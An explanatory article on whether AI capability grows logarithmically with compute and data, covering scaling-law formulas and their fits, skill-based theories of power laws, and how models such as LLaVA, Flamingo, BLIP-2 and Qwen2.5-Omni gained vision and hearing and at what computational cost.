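# Do AI systems gain new senses and capabilities on a logarithmic learning curve?

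## The claim and the curves it could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. During training, developers feed it text from books, websites and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the network slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Early models handled only text. Within a few years, developers had built versions that describe photographs, transcribe speech and generate video, and researchers have tried related methods on touch, smell and the control of robots.

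Over the same period, a rule of thumb spread that an AI system's ability grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it. If the rule holds, raising spending from one million dollars to ten million brings as much improvement as raising it from ten million to a hundred million. People apply the rule to everything from the accuracy of an image classifier to the yearly progress of the whole field. Several other curves nearly match a logarithm over a modest range and diverge from it only further out, where most forecasts lie.

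### The vocabulary

A *modality* is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound or robot movement. The model processes all of them as *tokens*, which are pieces of words, patches of images or slices of sound. The adjustable numbers inside a model are its *parameters*, and their count is the model's size. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Training usually passes over each token once, which takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. A model with a billion parameters and twenty billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about four million times as many.

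To give a language model sight or hearing, developers often start with an *encoder*, a network that turns an image or a sound into a list of numbers that the language model can use. *Late fusion* means adding the new modality to a model already trained on text, while *early fusion* means training on several modalities from the start. Either way, the model may be a *mixture of experts*, in which each token uses only some of many parallel sub-networks. The computation per token can then stay modest even if the model has an enormous number of parameters, so N in the 6ND rule is the number of parameters each token uses.

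Researchers usually measure a model's progress during training by its *loss*, the average prediction error on data held back from training. For text, the error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in eight gives 2.08, and certainty gives zero. No model reaches zero loss on real text, because most sentences could have continued in more than one way. The *floor* is the part of the loss that no amount of data or compute removes, and the rest is the *reducible loss*. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper on scaling, identifies the floor with the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face.

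Loss is convenient for engineers, but users can learn very little from it about what a model can do. To measure that, researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions on which they compare models, or a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### Altman's statement

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has stated the boldest form of the rule. In his February essay *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he mainly meant data and the computation that goes into training the model and producing its answers. He added that one can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains, and that the scaling laws that predict these gains hold over many orders of magnitude. A scaling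 law is an equation that researchers fit to the performance of a series of increasingly large models and then use to forecast the performance of the next one.

Altman's sentence is about intelligence, but the best-known scaling laws describe loss, and they are power laws. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so one could always pick a scale that makes his sentence true by definition. It becomes testable only once intelligence is measured on an independently chosen scale, such as loss, a benchmark score or a time horizon.

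Another of Altman's three observations is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", which could make investment attractive despite the logarithm. Suppose each further point of intelligence took ten times the resources and also multiplied the value by ten. Value would then grow in proportion to spending. If value grew faster than that, each dollar would return more than the one before. The essay offers no measurement of how value grows, though the case for ever larger investment depends on this at least as much as on the scaling laws.

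### Four different horizontal axes

Much of the confusion about logarithmic progress comes from people plotting different things. At least four quantities turn up on the horizontal axis.

The oldest is the number of examples. In 2017, for example, researchers reported that accuracy in image recognition rose with the logarithm of the number of training pictures, a very literal case of the rule.

Training compute is more complicated, because a developer can spend it on more parameters or on more tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, start from the standard formula, which goes back to work from 2022 on a model named Chinchilla:

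L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, the term with N is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for having too little data. The *compute-optimal split* is the division of a compute budget C between size and data that gives the lowest loss. Substituting C/(6N) for D and minimizing the loss over N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio at the optimum, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent for compute is 0.05, and ten times the compute should go into about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. A developer who adds only data cannot get the loss below E + A/N^α, so the resources inside Altman's logarithm are not interchangeable.

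A developer can also keep the finished model's parameters fixed and vary the compute it uses to answer. The model uses more compute when it writes a longer chain of reasoning, or makes several attempts and picks one. There is no reason to expect this curve to have the same slope as the one for training compute.

Finally, a graph can plot capability against calendar time, which is not itself a resource. Over a year, developers get more chips, better algorithms and lower prices. Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. A graph against time combines all of these changes, so a straight line on it doesn't by itself show the return on any one of them.

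### Four formulas

Write x for the input, whichever it is, and y for the result.

The *logarithmic curve* is

y = c + b · log₁₀ x

Each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount b, and it goes on doing so forever.

The *power law* with a floor is

L = E + A · x^(−a)

Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the reducible loss by the same fraction, 10^(−a), where a is the exponent. The loss approaches E but never reaches it.

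The *S-shaped curve*, or sigmoid, is

y = M / (1 + e^(−s(u − m))), with u = log₁₀ x

It starts flat, rises, and levels off at a ceiling M. The number m marks the halfway point and s sets the steepness.

The *exponential*, which people mostly use for growth over time, is

y = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

The result doubles every T years, so that equal steps of time multiply it where they would merely add to a straight line.

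Which of these names applies depends on both axes of the plot. If the time horizon of the best models doubles at regular intervals, the horizon in hours grows exponentially with the date, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. If compute also grows exponentially over time, the horizon follows a power law in compute. So one person can correctly describe a set of measurements as explosive growth while another correctly describes the same set as steady growth.

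*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits its loss measurements with both a power law and an exponential decay, in which each fixed addition to x removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when the amount of data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when model size varied. These results rule out the exponential decay, but a logarithm is much harder to distinguish from a power law.

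### Why a small exponent looks logarithmic

Let k be the factor by which compute has grown since some starting point. The fraction of the reducible loss that remains under a power law is k^(−a). This is the same as e^(−a ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the exponential function has a standard expansion:

k^(−a) = 1 − a ln k + (a ln k)²/2 − …

When a ln k is small, the squared and later terms hardly matter, which leaves 1 − a ln k, a logarithmic curve. With a = 0.05, about the size researchers find for language models, the two curves compare as follows.

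| Growth in compute | Power law: fraction left | Logarithmic line: fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 100 times | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 10,000 times | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| about 5 × 10⁸ times | 0.368 | 0 |

After one tenfold step the curves differ by 0.006 of the reducible loss, which a little noise would hide. After four steps they differ by 0.09. The logarithmic line reaches zero at ln k = 20, or k near 5 × 10⁸, where the power law still leaves more than a third of the reducible loss. Beyond that point the logarithmic line puts the loss below the floor, which is impossible. Anyone extrapolating from a hundredfold range needs some reason other than the quality of the fit to choose between the two curves.

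The power law is also the more discouraging of the two. Under it, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 10.9% of the original reducible loss, and the fourth removes 7.7%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

The resemblance holds only when the exponent is small. With an exponent of 0.75, ten times the input leaves 0.18 of the reducible loss, while the logarithmic line is already far below zero. Some published exponents are too small because the fits left out the floor, which makes progress look more logarithmic than it is. For example, a loss that starts at 2, with a floor of 1 and a true exponent of 0.1, falls to 1.398 after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A power law fitted through those two points without a floor has an exponent of 0.039. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this mistake can easily shrink an exponent by more than a factor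 of two.

### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot follow a logarithmic curve forever. If a model goes from 40% to 50% when its compute grows tenfold, on a logarithmic curve it would reach 100% after five more tenfold increases and 110% after six. Its scores must therefore fall below the curve by the sixth increase.

An S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle, so researchers who test different parts of the same curve can reach different conclusions. On a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1 per tenfold step in compute, successive steps give scores of about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. A researcher who tested only the middle three models would see gains of 23 points each time and report a logarithmic law. One who tested only the weakest three would see gains of 7 and then 15 points and report acceleration. The strongest three would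 show gains of 15 and then 7 points, which would suggest that progress was running out.

This objection doesn't apply to Altman's version, because intelligence as Altman uses the word has no maximum score. But the claim then requires an open-ended scale, which someone has to build.

### How a logarithm gives steady yearly gains

Logarithmic returns would lead to stagnation if compute, C, rose by a fixed amount each year. Going from one unit to two raises log₁₀ C by 0.30, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.04. But developers have been multiplying their compute. If C grows exponentially, by a factor g every year, then log₁₀ C rises by log₁₀ g every year, and a score that follows b · log₁₀ C rises by the same amount, b · log₁₀ g, each year.

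Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year, or 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. It also reports that the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute. That surely overstates the effect of training compute, because algorithms improved and models spent more compute on answering during the same years. Still, a steady yearly rise is what a logarithmic law would produce when compute grows by the same factor each year.

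The rise would slow if compute grew more slowly. Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will hit that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic curve, that would cut the yearly gain by about a fifth, unless developers made up for it with more chips.

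A larger slowdown could come later. The top companies have been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and Epoch AI points out that this has to stop once they hold most of it. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year. If the growth of training compute fell to that rate, the yearly gain would shrink by more than 40%, even though the underlying law had not changed.

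### Where power laws might come from

None of this explains why the loss should follow a power law. One influential answer is that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and training picks up the most often useful skills first. How often each skill is useful follows a power law, much as word frequencies do, with a few skills needed constantly and a huge number almost never.

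The derivation ranks the skills by usefulness and assumes that skill number k matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)). It also assumes that each prediction depends on just one skill, and that the loss on it drops from a high value to a low one when the model acquires that skill. A model with the first n skills still has a high loss on predictions that need a later skill, and their combined share is proportional to n^(−α). The average loss is therefore a floor plus a constant times n^(−α), which is a power law in the number of skills.

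Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n grows in proportion to N and the exponent for model size is α. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill. Rare skills therefore require far more text, and the exponent for data is α/(1 + α), slightly smaller than the one for model size. On this account, a small exponent means a long tail of rare skills. With α = 0.05, a model must learn a million times as many skills to halve its reducible loss.

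They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell abruptly, at a different moment for each, while the average loss over all 500 followed the power law that the theory requires.

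The theory was harder to test on real language. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, they measured an exponent, α, of 0.083 for model size, which implies that skill frequencies should fall off with a slope of −1.08. They then sorted 10,000 predictions of the smallest model into clusters that seemed to use the same internal machinery, and the cluster sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes agree within the error. But this is a weak test, because α is the slope's distance from −1. The clusters therefore give an α of 0.24 instead of 0.083, and the uncertainty is larger than the α they measured directly. They also found that on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes and not in one jump. They can explain this by saying that most predictions draw on many skills, but they concede that a gradual process might be the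 simpler explanation.

Later work by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded when models from four families first passed fixed accuracy thresholds on 91 small tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. This fits the idea of a common queue of skills, although the agreement dropped substantially when each threshold was set relative to the model's own best score. The study also found that skills depend on one another, which the original theory ignores. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it was built from.

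Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build such dependence into the theory. They order skills by how often each is useful, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. On 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, the model tended to learn the more frequent ones first, and the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language. A rival account, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), keeps the separate skills but has the model learn them one after another. Loss should then fall as fast with training steps as with model size, whereas in the original theory it falls more slowly with steps.

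A more basic challenge to the theory is that the loss can follow power laws even when the data contains none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks to predict random walks on a random graph of about 8,000 points, which is data without power laws. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. A power law in the loss therefore cannot count as evidence for a power law in the skills, and the theory needs more specific support.

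The skills theory and the Chinchilla formula make different predictions about how model size and data interact. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so extra data should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the skills theory, a small model has no room for the rare skills that extra data would teach it, so larger models should benefit more. Xu and colleagues tested this by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text from 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text as often as was useful. Larger models did benefit more. A formula from the skills theory missed the measured losses by 0.0125 on average, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla's, with one fewer adjustable number. A softened version, which adds a number for how sharply the limit shifts from parameters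 to data, reduced the error to 0.0080.

The models were tiny by current standards, and they reused scarce text, whereas the Chinchilla formula was meant for a single pass over fresh text. Xu and colleagues also mention a concurrent proposal, based on what networks of a given size can express, that leads to the same scaling behaviour. The better fit is good evidence that size and data are coupled, but weaker evidence that separate skills couple them.

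## How a language model is given sight and hearing

The scaling formulas count tokens, but photographs and recordings don't come as tokens. A language model replaces each text token with a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers, and all its later layers work on those vectors. A developer can therefore feed in vectors from another source, as long as they have the right length and training has made them useful to the model. Most methods of adding sight and hearing turn images or sound into such vectors.

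### One image, step by step

LLaVA is the simplest of the well-known late-fusion designs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) built it by joining two networks that others had already trained: Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's language model LLaMA, and the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021.

The encoder takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that add information from the other patches to each vector. A patch of brown fur therefore gets a different vector in a picture of a dog than in a picture of a coat. The result is 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

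Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version works with vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the encoder's output doesn't fit yet. The *projector* makes it fit. In LLaVA it is a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output and H is the set of vectors that goes into the language model. W contains 1,024 × 5,120 adjustable numbers, about 5.2 million, which is 0.04% of the size of the language model. The vectors in H can lie anywhere in the space the word vectors occupy and don't have to match any word.

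LLaVA places these 256 vectors next to the vectors of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence as it would process text. It writes the answer one token at a time, with probability

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the answer's i-th token. Training uses the ordinary text loss and counts it only on the answer. The model never has to predict any part of the image, so LLaVA can describe pictures but can't draw them.

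Using more vectors per image preserves more detail, but each vector takes the language model as much computation as a text token. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, represented each image with two vectors. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, used 32, which a small network of 188 million parameters extracts from the encoder's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, six months after the original. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors because it takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, and it replaces LLaVA's single matrix with a two-layer network.

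Flamingo, a DeepMind model (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), connects the two networks differently. It reduces each image to 64 vectors but keeps them out of the text sequence. It adds new layers between the language model's existing ones, where each text token takes a weighted average of the image's vectors. The model multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and the image gains influence only as training moves α away from zero.

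### A second of sound

Sound is processed in much the same way. One second of speech might be recorded as 16,000 measurements of air pressure. Software typically cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the strength of about a hundred frequency bands in each. This produces a spectrogram, which is in effect a picture of the sound with 100 columns per second.

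An audio encoder then turns the columns into vectors. A common choice is the encoder from Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. This encoder merges neighbouring columns, which leaves 50 vectors per second. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that Alibaba released in March 2025, averages these vectors in pairs, so each remaining vector covers about 40 milliseconds. The second of speech enters the language model as 25 vectors of the model's width.

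People speak two or three words a second, or roughly three or four text tokens, so the recording takes up about seven times as much room as a transcript would. But the vectors can carry tone of voice, laughter and background noise, which a transcript loses. In ChatGPT's first voice mode, one model transcribed what the user said, a second generated a text reply, and a third converted the reply to speech.

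### How the encoder learned to see

The projector can be tiny because the encoder has already done most of the visual processing. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text, all collected from the internet. Its developers first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), that network learned to recognize standard object categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that ignored word order. Switching to an easier task, matching whole captions to images, made learning another four times as efficient.

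The matching task works as follows. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a vector, and the training program computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between image i and caption j for every combination in a batch. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates similar captions. A matching term does the same for each caption across all the images. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the encoder had to pick out the right caption for each image from among 32,767 wrong ones. To do well at this, it must give similar vectors to images that people describe in similar words.

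The language model therefore receives vectors that already reflect distinctions people put into words. The other part of the explanation is what the model has learned about the visible world from text.

### Two stages of training

LLaVA's training had two stages. The first, *alignment*, used 595,000 captioned images from the web. Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model, leaving their parameters unchanged, and trained only the projector. For each image, the model received an instruction such as "Describe the image concisely" and had to produce the original caption. Training could lower the loss only by adjusting the projector's matrix W so that its outputs led the language model to the right words.

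The second stage, *instruction tuning*, taught the model to answer questions and hold a conversation about an image. The encoder stayed frozen, but Liu and colleagues now trained the language model along with the projector. They used 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that required reasoning.

A text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote almost all of these examples, from which LLaVA learned to talk about images. In place of each image, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 several human-written captions and a list of the objects in the image with their coordinates. They then asked it to write questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture.

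Removing either stage made LLaVA perform worse. Without alignment, its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 90.9% to 85.8%. Without instruction tuning, its score on 90 questions about everyday photographs fell from 85.1 to 21.5. GPT-4 assigned that score by comparing LLaVA's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4 that had human descriptions of the photographs. GPT-4 had also written the training examples, so some of the gain from instruction tuning may reflect a shared style, but style alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop without it.

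Developers have disagreed about whether to freeze the language model. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues kept theirs frozen and found that training it on the captions as well lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, from 29.5% to 24.0%. They blamed the small number of captions compared with the text the model had learned from. Li and colleagues also wanted to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old abilities, so BLIP-2 keeps both large networks frozen and trains only the small one between them.

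But freezing a model also preserves its earlier behavior. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, replied "yes" to a user who asked for a detailed explanation of whether a picture was unusual. Liu and colleagues attributed such failures partly to ambiguous prompts in the training data and partly to the frozen language model, which left the small bridging network alone to control the length of answers. The two findings are compatible if the benefit of training the language model depends on the data, since varied conversations can teach it more than captions, which teach it little except how to write captions.

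### Early fusion, and models that draw and speak

Early fusion uses no separately trained encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each image into 256 patches, as LLaVA does. A single matrix then converts the raw pixel values of each patch into a vector for the main network, which learns vision and language together from scratch. Their usual training mix was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with pictures among the text, and 10% plain text. The network processed each text token using only what came before it, as language models do, but it could use all of an image's patches when processing any one of them.

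Shukor and colleagues use "early" and "late" fusion to describe where in the network images and text are combined. By their definition, a late-fusion model has a separate encoder, even if all its parts are trained together from the start. In most products, the separate encoder has also been trained separately, so people often use the terms to describe the timing of training. Researchers still disagree about which timing works better.

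Some early-fusion models turn images into tokens of the same kind as words. A compression network reduces the image to a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called the codebook. The entry's number becomes the token. Meta's Chameleon (2024) represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Replacing the vectors discards detail, and small print loses the most.

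A model with image tokens in its vocabulary can produce pictures as well as process them. It predicts the tokens one after another, as it predicts words, and a decoder turns the finished grid of tokens into pixels. Many other systems use *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. A language model can guide this process by supplying vectors that describe what the picture should contain.

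Speech works in similar ways. An audio codec, a network that compresses sound, represents a second of speech as a few dozen to several hundred tokens, and a decoder converts predicted tokens into a waveform. Qwen2.5-Omni uses two networks. The larger one writes the reply as text, and the smaller one predicts speech tokens from that text and the larger network's internal vectors. The model can therefore start speaking before it has finished the written reply. It processes incoming sound by late fusion but produces sound as tokens.

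### From Frozen to Gemini Omni

The sequence starts in June 2021 with Frozen, a model named after its frozen language model of 7 billion parameters. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing the error signal back through the language model without changing it. Frozen could answer questions about a picture although it had trained only on captions. It could also combine pictures with facts from text. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen named the Wright brothers, even though the captions contained no proper names.

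Frozen's vision was very poor. On VQAv2 it scored 29.5%, while a version trained with blacked-out images scored 26.2% by guessing from the questions. With four worked examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 38.2% and 33.3%. Frozen could also learn made-up names for two kinds of object from a few pictures of each. It then chose the right name about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but with five new names it did no better than chance.

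Flamingo followed in April 2022. It could handle short videos and text mixed with many images, and it learned new tasks from examples in the prompt. With 32 examples, it beat the best specialized systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks, although those systems had trained on about a thousand times as many examples of each task. BLIP-2, in January 2023, could follow simple written instructions about an image and took a small fraction of the resources to train that Flamingo did.

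LLaVA came out in April 2023 and made longer conversations possible. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA and BLIP-2 a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving taxi and asked what was unusual. BLIP-2 answered that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab, while LLaVA explained that people normally iron at home, on a stable surface. LLaVA also made elementary mistakes, such as wrongly confirming that there was strawberry yogurt in a fridge that contained strawberries and yogurt.

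OpenAI showed GPT-4 interpreting images in March 2023 and released this version, GPT-4V, to ChatGPT users that September. It could explain visual jokes, such as a photograph of chicken nuggets laid out like a world map with a caption about the beauty of the Earth from space. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training data or hardware.

In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, its first model to process text, images and sound in a single network and to answer in speech directly. It replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for GPT-4 in the older voice mode, which used three models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. Qwen2.5-Omni, an openly available model released the same month, takes in text, images, sound and video and answers in text and speech.

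The newest model in this line is Gemini Omni, which Google presented at its 2026 I/O conference. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes it as a model that can create anything from any input, "starting with video". Users can combine text, images, video and sound in one prompt and then revise the result in conversation. Characters and scenes persist from one revision to the next, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. However, 9to5Google reported that the first version produced only video and at first accepted sound only as samples of speech. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* lists the model's abilities and safety tests but does not give its training data, hardware or cost.

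The resources used are therefore much better documented for the early research models than for the products people use now. The table shows what the research models' developers reported for the added step alone. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and the A100 is an Nvidia chip.

| Model | Data for the added step | Hardware and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | about 3 million captioned images | 32 TPUv3 chips, about 12 hours | about 380 |
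| Flamingo (2022) | 2.1 billion image–text pairs, 27 million videos, 43 million web pages | 1,536 TPUv4 chips, 15 days | about 553,000 |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | 129 million images | 16 A100s, under 9 days | under 3,500 |
| LLaVA (2023) | 595,000 captioned images, 158,000 instruction examples | 8 A100s, under 14 hours | under 112 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 558,000 captioned images, 665,000 instruction examples | 8 A100s, about 26 hours | about 208 |

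### How quick was it?

GPT-4V reached the public only 27 months after Frozen, which could barely outperform a copy of itself that couldn't see the images. Speech input and output followed eight months later. But these dates are weak evidence about any learning curve, because a language model gains sight on the day someone connects it to an encoder. A graph of its ability over time would show a sudden jump even if both networks had improved slowly for years.

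The added step could also take very little computing time. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that training the 13-billion-parameter model on text took 135,168 A100-hours. LLaVA's two stages took at most 112, or 0.08% as much. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that LLaVA-1.5's language model was a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 368,640 A100-hours for the 13-billion-parameter size, and LLaVA-1.5's image training took 208, or 0.06% as much.

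The step can take a lot of computation, as it did for Flamingo. Flamingo's frozen language model was Chinchilla, which comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), also the source of the loss formula. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the 6ND rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A TPUv4 chip can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second. If Flamingo's chips ran at 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for large training runs, the visual training took about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of the number used for the text training.

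BLIP-2 used less than 1% of Flamingo's chip-hours but scored higher on VQAv2, 65.0% to 56.3%. Flamingo scored higher on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, by 50.6% to 45.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge. Their results also suggest that BLIP-2's performance depended heavily on the existing networks it was built from. With the same encoder and a nearly identical bridge, replacing the frozen language model with one about half the size, but trained to follow instructions, raised the VQAv2 score from 52.6% to 63.0%.

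The biggest omission from the low estimates is the compute used to train the encoder. OpenAI trained the largest transformer version of CLIP, the one LLaVA uses, on 256 of Nvidia's older V100 chips for 12 days, or about 73,700 chip-hours. An A100's peak speed is about 2.5 times a V100's, so this equals roughly 29,500 A100-hours. By that estimate, training the encoder took more than 260 times as much compute as LLaVA's own training, and about 22% as much as LLaMA's text training.

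The number of examples changes even more. CLIP's training went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, processing 12.8 billion images, counting repeats. LLaVA's training used its captioned images once and its instruction examples three times, or about 1.1 million images counted the same way. For every image LLaVA's own training processed, its CLIP encoder had already processed about 12,000. Flamingo's encoder was also trained separately, on 2.1 billion image–text pairs using 512 chips.

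Frozen gives some idea of what happens without this preparation, since its encoder started untrained. It scored 29.5% on VQAv2, while the smallest Flamingo model scored 49.2% with a language model a fifth the size. Flamingo also had far more data for the added step and a better connection between the networks, so the encoder doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, none of the systems in this sequence got good vision from a few million images and a language model alone.

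The total computation needed before a machine can discuss a photograph includes training both the image encoder and the language model, and LLaVA's 14 hours are a negligible part of it. The next laboratory would not have to repeat either, because anyone could download OpenAI's encoder and Meta had made LLaMA available to researchers. A count of only the computation that laboratory must do can therefore leave out the encoder, but it should leave out the text training too.

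The added step has also grown. LLaVA remains the textbook example, and the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its bridge as deliberately simple. A later version, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), reports 22 million instruction examples, about 140 times as many as the original. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1% on the English version of MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had scored 64.3% two years earlier. Better language models and encoders contributed to that gain.

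Qwen2.5-Omni's developers used still more training to add sight and hearing. After an initial stage with the language model frozen, they trained the whole network on about 1.2 trillion further tokens of images, video and sound. That is about 7% of the 18 trillion tokens used to train the underlying text model, and some eighty times LLaVA's share. The figure excludes the training of the encoders that Qwen2.5-Omni started from.

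## What text-only training already teaches about images

LLaVA learned from so few examples partly because its image encoder could already tell taxis, irons and strawberries apart. Its language model had also learned from text what people use these objects for, where people keep them and, to a surprising extent, what the objects look like.

Text-only models learn a good deal about the senses. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024) had such models write code that draws objects and scenes. A vision system trained only on pictures made this way could process natural photographs. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), OpenAI's GPT models rated the similarity of pairs of stimuli, such as colours, tastes or musical tones. The ratings correlated with human ratings in all six domains, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. *Analyzing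 the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) points out that people blind from birth also understand many visual concepts much as sighted people do.

### Models that differ only in what they have read

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, investigated which kinds of text training help a model learn to interpret images. They trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of web text ranging from zero to 100 billion tokens. They then gave every model the same visual training, using an encoder related to CLIP that supplied 576 vectors per image. They trained the projector on one million captioned images and used 3.5 million instruction examples, about two million of them with images, to train the model to answer questions. Any difference in the final scores therefore had to come from the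 language model's size or the text it was trained on.

The scores came from 16 benchmarks in four groups. "General" covers everyday questions about a picture, and "Knowledge" covers science, mathematics and diagrams. A third group covers reading text and charts in images. "Vision-Centric" covers counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

Larger models and more training text both raised the overall average, but the four groups of tests improved in different ways. General and Knowledge scores rose fairly steadily with both. Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On the Vision-Centric tests, the largest models kept improving with more text after the smaller ones had levelled off. So even with identical visual training, no single curve relates the amount of training text to visual ability.

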